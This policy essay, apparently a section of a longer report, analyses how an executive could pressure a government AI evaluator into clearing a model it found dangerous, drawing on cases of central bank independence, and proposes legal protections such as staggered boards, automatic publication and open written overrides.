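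Congress could still copy other parts of the Fed's design, because *Slaughter* concerns only dismissal. It could give an evaluator several members with staggered terms, require the Senate to confirm each one, and bar the president from naming acting replacements. It could also fund the evaluator outside the yearly budget. The Supreme Court upheld such funding in 2024 for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Fed. A president could then dismiss every member at will, but would need the Senate to confirm replacements who would clear a model the evaluator had halted. Congress would also have to decide what happens to a halted model while the seats are empty, because if it may go ahead unless the evaluator objects, the president could clear it by firing every member.

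## What the cases predict for an evaluator ordered to clear a national champion

Suppose a legislature has given an AI evaluator more protection than the American and British evaluators have today. Its head serves a fixed five-year term, and the executive can dismiss them only for cause. The evaluator tests a new model from the country's leading developer and finds that its ability to carry out cyberattacks exceeds the danger threshold. The developer has committed to pause in such cases, so the finding stops a release planned for two weeks later. A foreign competitor is about to release a similar model, and the executive wants the evaluator to clear the developer's model before the planned release date.

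A two-week deadline is realistic. Donald Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models set a voluntary review window of up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Next Web reported that Trump rejected that draft over concerns that it "could dull America’s edge on AI technology". In June, the Commerce Department halted and then cleared two Anthropic models within 18 days.

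### Seven ways to get a clearance

The likelihoods in the table are judgements based on the central bank cases, not measured frequencies.

| Route | How likely within two weeks | What could stop it | How long that took in the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private request | Almost certain | The head's refusal, or exposure | Decades before the public learned of Nixon's and Reagan's pressure |
| Public attack | Likely if the finding is already public | Nothing in law | No case |
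| Investigation of the head | Possible, mainly as a threat | A judge | 61 days for the subpoenas to the Fed |
| Suspension | Likely if the law forbids dismissal | A judge | A year in Latvia, never in Nigeria |
| Dismissal | Unlikely with for-cause protection, likely without it | A judge | 1 day in Argentina, 15 in the United States, never in Turkey |
| Loyal acting successor | Almost certain after any removal | A rule that the executive can't choose the replacement alone | No delay, if the rule exists |
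| Changed mandate | Likely if the executive wrote the mandate | A threshold fixed by statute | Two years before Argentina's Congress rewrote the bank's charter |

An official can privately ask the evaluator for something short of a lie, such as repeating the tests with the developer's safeguards switched on, calling the result preliminary, or reading an ambiguous threshold more generously. Each of these can be reasonable, and if the head of the evaluator already had doubts, they may agree sincerely, as Arthur Burns may have done with Richard Nixon.

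In Lohmann's account, a central banker under pressure gives way a little and so avoids dismissal. This is easy with interest rates, which can move by a quarter point. A model is either above the threshold or below it, so the head of an evaluator has less room to compromise and is more likely to give in completely or end up in open conflict. The closest equivalent to a quarter-point cut is a partial release, such as to a few vetted customers, and a head who wanted to avoid a fight would probably suggest one.

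Publicly attacking an evaluator is riskier for a president than attacking Jerome Powell was for Trump. The Fed's interest rate was already public, but a president who denounces a secret finding reveals that the evaluator considers the model dangerous. Critics can avoid this by attacking the evaluators instead of the finding. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes the risks of AI seriously. Such attacks don't clear a model, but they make it easier to defend removing an evaluator later.

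Investigators would have plenty to examine, because an evaluator's staff handle secrets, talk to foreign counterparts and may have worked for the companies whose models they test. But an investigation gets a model cleared within two weeks only if it frightens the head of the evaluator into clearing it.

Suspension suits the deadline better because it lets a deputy sign the clearance the same day, and it looks temporary and moderate. The executive could also withdraw the head's permission to see classified information, which would stop the head from reading the evaluator's own results. No central banker in these cases faced this. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of such a decision.

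If the law does not protect an evaluator's head from dismissal, the executive can skip all this. Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI, the American evaluator, four days after he started.

A successor still has to deal with the test records and with staff who know what they contain. The successor could order new tests and stop as soon as one came out well, or declare the old results too pessimistic. An acting head has a particular reason to please the executive, who can end the appointment at any time or make it permanent. CAISI has had only an acting head since July 2026.

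A government can change an evaluator's mandate without fighting any individual, so today's evaluators will probably face such a change soon after a private request fails. If only an executive document sets the threshold, the executive can raise it immediately or give the decision to another agency. It can also stop publication, as the Trump administration reportedly tried to do at CAISI.

The executive might not need the evaluator's clearance, because it could ask the developer to drop its commitment to pause. ABC News reported that in September 2026 Trump asked leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. A company can quickly abandon a voluntary promise. The developer would probably still prefer a clearance, because it could then share the blame with the evaluator if the model did harm.

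Courts would usually rule too late to help the evaluator. Five of the attacks on central bankers went to court. With a 14-day deadline, only Martín Redrado of Argentina would have had a favourable ruling in time. With 30 days, Lisa Cook would also have had one, and with 90 days, so would Jerome Powell. Latvia's governor and Lamido Sanusi of Nigeria would have needed more than 90 days.

Even if a court quickly reinstates the evaluator's head, it may not undo the clearance, and by then the developer may have released the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

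The executive would therefore probably get its clearance, or something that served the same purpose, within the two weeks. For-cause protection would affect how it did so more than whether it succeeded. A different outcome would be most likely if the evaluator's head publicly refused in the first days, while legislators and judges could still act. Powell did this within two days of receiving the subpoenas.

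### How far an evaluator resembles a central bank

Several central bankers survived attacks like these, but an evaluator would lack much of what helped them. Falling markets may have helped persuade Trump not to fire Powell in July 2025, but no market price depends on an AI evaluator's honesty. If the developer is publicly traded, its shares would probably rise after a clearance, honest or not. Market pressure gives real but limited protection, since it did not stop Recep Tayyip Erdoğan from attacking Turkey's central bank, and a senator did more than investors to end the investigation of Powell.

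Secrecy does more damage, because outsiders can't check a clearance against a standard they haven't seen. The White House has not published its testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it also declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model carried out a cyberattack would help people repeat it.

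Central banks also set interest rates several times a year, so a governor who gives in once can hold firm at the next meeting, and economists can look for a pattern in the decisions. An evaluator may face its hardest case only once, with no earlier example of a model crossing the threshold to compare it with. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government may keep its promise because it will need people to believe it next time, but an executive who cares about one AI model has little reason to think about next time. This difference will matter less if developers keep producing AI models close to the threshold.

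A central bank can set interest rates without anyone's permission, but an evaluator that relies on developers for access may not get to see the next model if it blocks the current one. The developer can also dispute how the testers used the model, for instance by objecting that no customer could run it without safeguards.

International rivalry makes overriding a finding more attractive. Halting a country's best AI model may let a competitor catch up, a risk that doesn't arise from keeping interest rates high. In the opening of his June order, published in the Federal Register, Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". A government can honestly believe that delay is more dangerous than the model. Rivalry can also make a government want an accurate finding, since a foreign power could steal a model that is good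 at cyberattacks and use it against the country that built it.

Few members of the public would defend an evaluator. Lohmann notes that voters notice when a government devalues the currency or sacks a central banker, but hardly care about a monetary target they have never heard of. An AI danger threshold is more like the monetary target. Most adults have lived through rising prices, but they can't see the harm an evaluator prevents. ABC News describes growing public anxiety about AI agents that escape control, so support may develop, perhaps after a serious accident.

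An evaluator has an advantage over a central bank because a second team can repeat its test on the same model, whereas nobody can rerun 2021 in Turkey with a different interest rate. A finding of danger is especially easy to confirm, since one successful attack shows that the model can carry out that attack. A failed attempt may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and claims about a model's safety should meet the same standard. But the second team needs access before the release, and most outsiders get the model only afterwards, with its safeguards on.

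Staff can also resign publicly, and skilled AI researchers can find other work more easily than most civil servants. But the former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISI's new ties to the White House withheld their names to avoid repercussions for people still working there. Anyone who disclosed classified results could also face prosecution.

Foreign evaluators can publish findings that a government wants to suppress, but they too need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). A similar order would stop foreign evaluators from testing a model when their opinion mattered most.

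Most of these advantages take effect after the release. They make the truth about a false clearance fairly likely to come out eventually, but it is much less likely to come out within two weeks.

### When overriding pays

A simple rule can illustrate how these differences combine. Suppose the executive overrides the evaluator when the gain exceeds the expected cost:

G > L + d × M

G is what the executive gains from the release, and L is the burden of getting around the law, including lawsuits and delay. The variable d is the chance that the public finds out, and M is the political damage if it does. The numbers below are invented.

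| Situation | G | L | d | M | Expected cost | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure is likely | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 20 | 21 | No |
| The finding is secret | 10 | 3 | 0.2 | 20 | 7 | Yes |
| The finding is secret, but the law is stronger | 10 | 7 | 0.2 | 20 | 11 | No |
| Exposure is likely, but few voters care | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Exposure is likely, but foreign rivalry is intense | 25 | 3 | 0.9 | 20 | 21 | Yes |

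With the values in the first row, the executive holds back if the chance of exposure is at least 35%. Secrecy therefore matters a great deal if the public would care, but hardly at all otherwise. In the last row, the gain is so large that even certain exposure, which would bring the loss to 23, does not deter the executive.

A law can raise the political penalty for an override as well as the legal one. Suppose that without for-cause protection L would be 0 and M only 10, because firing the head would break no rule that the public could point to. With a 90% chance of exposure, the expected penalty would be 9, and the executive would override. Adding the protection raises the expected penalty to 21. Only 3 of the 12 additional points come from the legal obstacle, and the other 9 come from having a rule that the public can see being broken. This is Lohmann's explanation of how a law can restrain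 the politicians who could repeal it.

The rule assumes that the executive correctly judges what it stands to gain and lose. Erdoğan thought that low interest rates would reduce inflation, and a president may be just as convinced that the evaluator is wrong about the model. The rule also treats exposure next week and exposure in five years as equally damaging, but a president who expects to have left office by then will care much less about the later one.

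### Protections that the cases support

Given the short deadline, the law should above all settle what happens while a dispute is unresolved. It could keep a finding in force until the evaluator withdraws it through its normal procedure, and bar an acting head from withdrawing it alone. Goodluck Jonathan was able to suspend Sanusi and let his term as governor run out. Under this rule, an executive would gain much less from keeping the evaluator's head out of office. The law should also treat a suspension as a removal, as the EU court did in Latvia's case.

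A board with staggered terms would make removing one member less useful. Cook has one of twelve votes on American interest rates, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's appointees lost a 5–4 vote in Brazil because he had not yet filled enough seats. If an evaluator had five board members and one term ended each year, a president who faced a united board could not appoint a majority until the third year. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president could probably fire the whole board if it had the power to halt models, but firing three or more people is harder to explain than firing one. The board should vote only on whether the test results cross the threshold, because its members may know less about the tests than the staff do.

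Who appoints the board also matters. Lohmann describes how Germany's regional governments, which chose most of the central bank's council, defended the bank whenever the national government tried to change its structure. They cared little about inflation and mainly wanted to protect their power to appoint. The national government eventually got roughly the changes it wanted, but only after delay and political damage. Regional governments, opposition parties or allied countries could choose some of an AI evaluator's board members, which would give them their own reasons to defend the evaluator. In the United States, the Constitution's rules on appointments would probably limit such a board to giving advice.

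Access to a court outside the executive's control helped Cook and Latvia's governor. A statute protecting an evaluator should name the court and set a deadline in days. It should also keep the evaluator's head in office until the court rules, because American judges do not do so consistently. The Supreme Court suspended an order returning Rebecca Slaughter to the Federal Trade Commission while it considered the case, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it let Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, stay in her job while she sued. Protection for the scientists who run the tests is also uncertain. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that *Slaughter* could be used to argue that the president may remove lower-ranking officials too.

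Automatic publication would do the most to raise the chance of exposure. The evaluator would publish its conclusions a fixed number of days after finishing its tests, without needing anyone's approval. Sanusi's warning outlasted his suspension because the Senate already had it. But his first figure was wrong, which is a reason to give the developer and a second team a few days to check the result before publication.

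An evaluator can publish its finding without publishing all the evidence. Lohmann argues that a good institution is transparent to some audiences but not others. The public could see whether the model crossed the threshold, a legislative committee could read the classified evidence, and a trusted foreign evaluator could repeat the tests. A successor who wanted to reverse the finding would then have to contradict people who had seen the evidence.

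Using several evaluators would reduce dependence on any one of them. If each of three evaluators has a 50% chance of giving in to pressure, and they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is 12.5%. But a campaign like the one Curi describes could discredit several evaluators at once, especially if their staff come from the same circles, and the developer could deny them all access.

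More evaluators also mean more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly reports danger for 5% of safe models and any one report halts a model, three independent evaluators would wrongly halt about 14% of safe models. A sensible compromise is to let a single report trigger a short pause while the other evaluators try to reproduce the result.

None of these protections is certain to work in a new setting. Lohmann warns that formal institutions often fail when countries copy them without the audiences that made them work. An evaluator with the Fed's statute would not have the Fed's century of history or the investors who watch it. This is a reason to prioritize protections that bring in an audience, such as publication and outside appointments, over stricter wording about dismissal.

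### Whether an elected government should be able to overrule the evaluator

This protection may seem undemocratic. The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) argued that voters can hold a president responsible only if the president controls the officials who carry out the law. The majority quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", and added that Congress and the courts may not "saddle" a president with subordinates "with whom he cannot work". They also argued that agencies free of the president often become more obedient to Congress instead of truly independent.

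The argument is especially strong for AI. Accepting some risk of cyberattacks in return for economic growth or a military advantage is a political choice. An evaluator has no special knowledge of how a foreign rival will behave, and its head is unelected. In wartime, a government might have good reasons to release a model that the evaluator had correctly found dangerous.

But this supports a power to overrule the evaluator's finding, not to change it. Whether a model can break into a power grid is a question of fact, and winning an election does not help anyone answer it. Elected politicians should decide what to do about such a model. The law could let the executive release a model despite the finding, provided it signs a written order, publishes it alongside the finding and gives the legislature its reasons. Voters would then know whom to blame, which was Hamilton's concern, whereas secret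 pressure on an evaluator hides who is responsible.

Canada's central bank has worked under a similar rule since 1967. The finance minister may give the governor a written directive on monetary policy but must publish it, and no minister is known to have used the power. Lohmann would want overrides to remain possible. In her view, the penalty for an override should be light enough that it is sometimes worth accepting, and well-informed people should be able to forgive an override that the circumstances justify.

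A legal override may not stop secret pressure by itself. Suppose that overruling the evaluator openly would bring public criticism equal to a loss of 8, in the units of the earlier illustration. The executive would accept that loss for a gain of 10. But if the finding is secret, pressuring the evaluator privately carries an expected loss of only 7, so the executive would still choose that. Once automatic publication raises the chance of exposure to 90%, the expected loss from private pressure rises to 21, and the executive would lose less by overruling the evaluator openly. An override power therefore works best together with strong protection for the finding.

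An open override also has weaknesses. If voters ignore overrides, a government could overrule every unwelcome finding with little political risk. Many of the people whom a dangerous model could harm live abroad or are too young to vote, so the government's election gives it less authority over the risks they bear. Voters also can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, whereas they can reverse a bad interest rate policy at the next election. For the most serious dangers, the legislature could require its own approval before an override takes effect, as Brazil requires 41 senators to approve a governor's dismissal. It could also require the executive to renew any override every few months and defend it again as evidence about the model's effects comes in.
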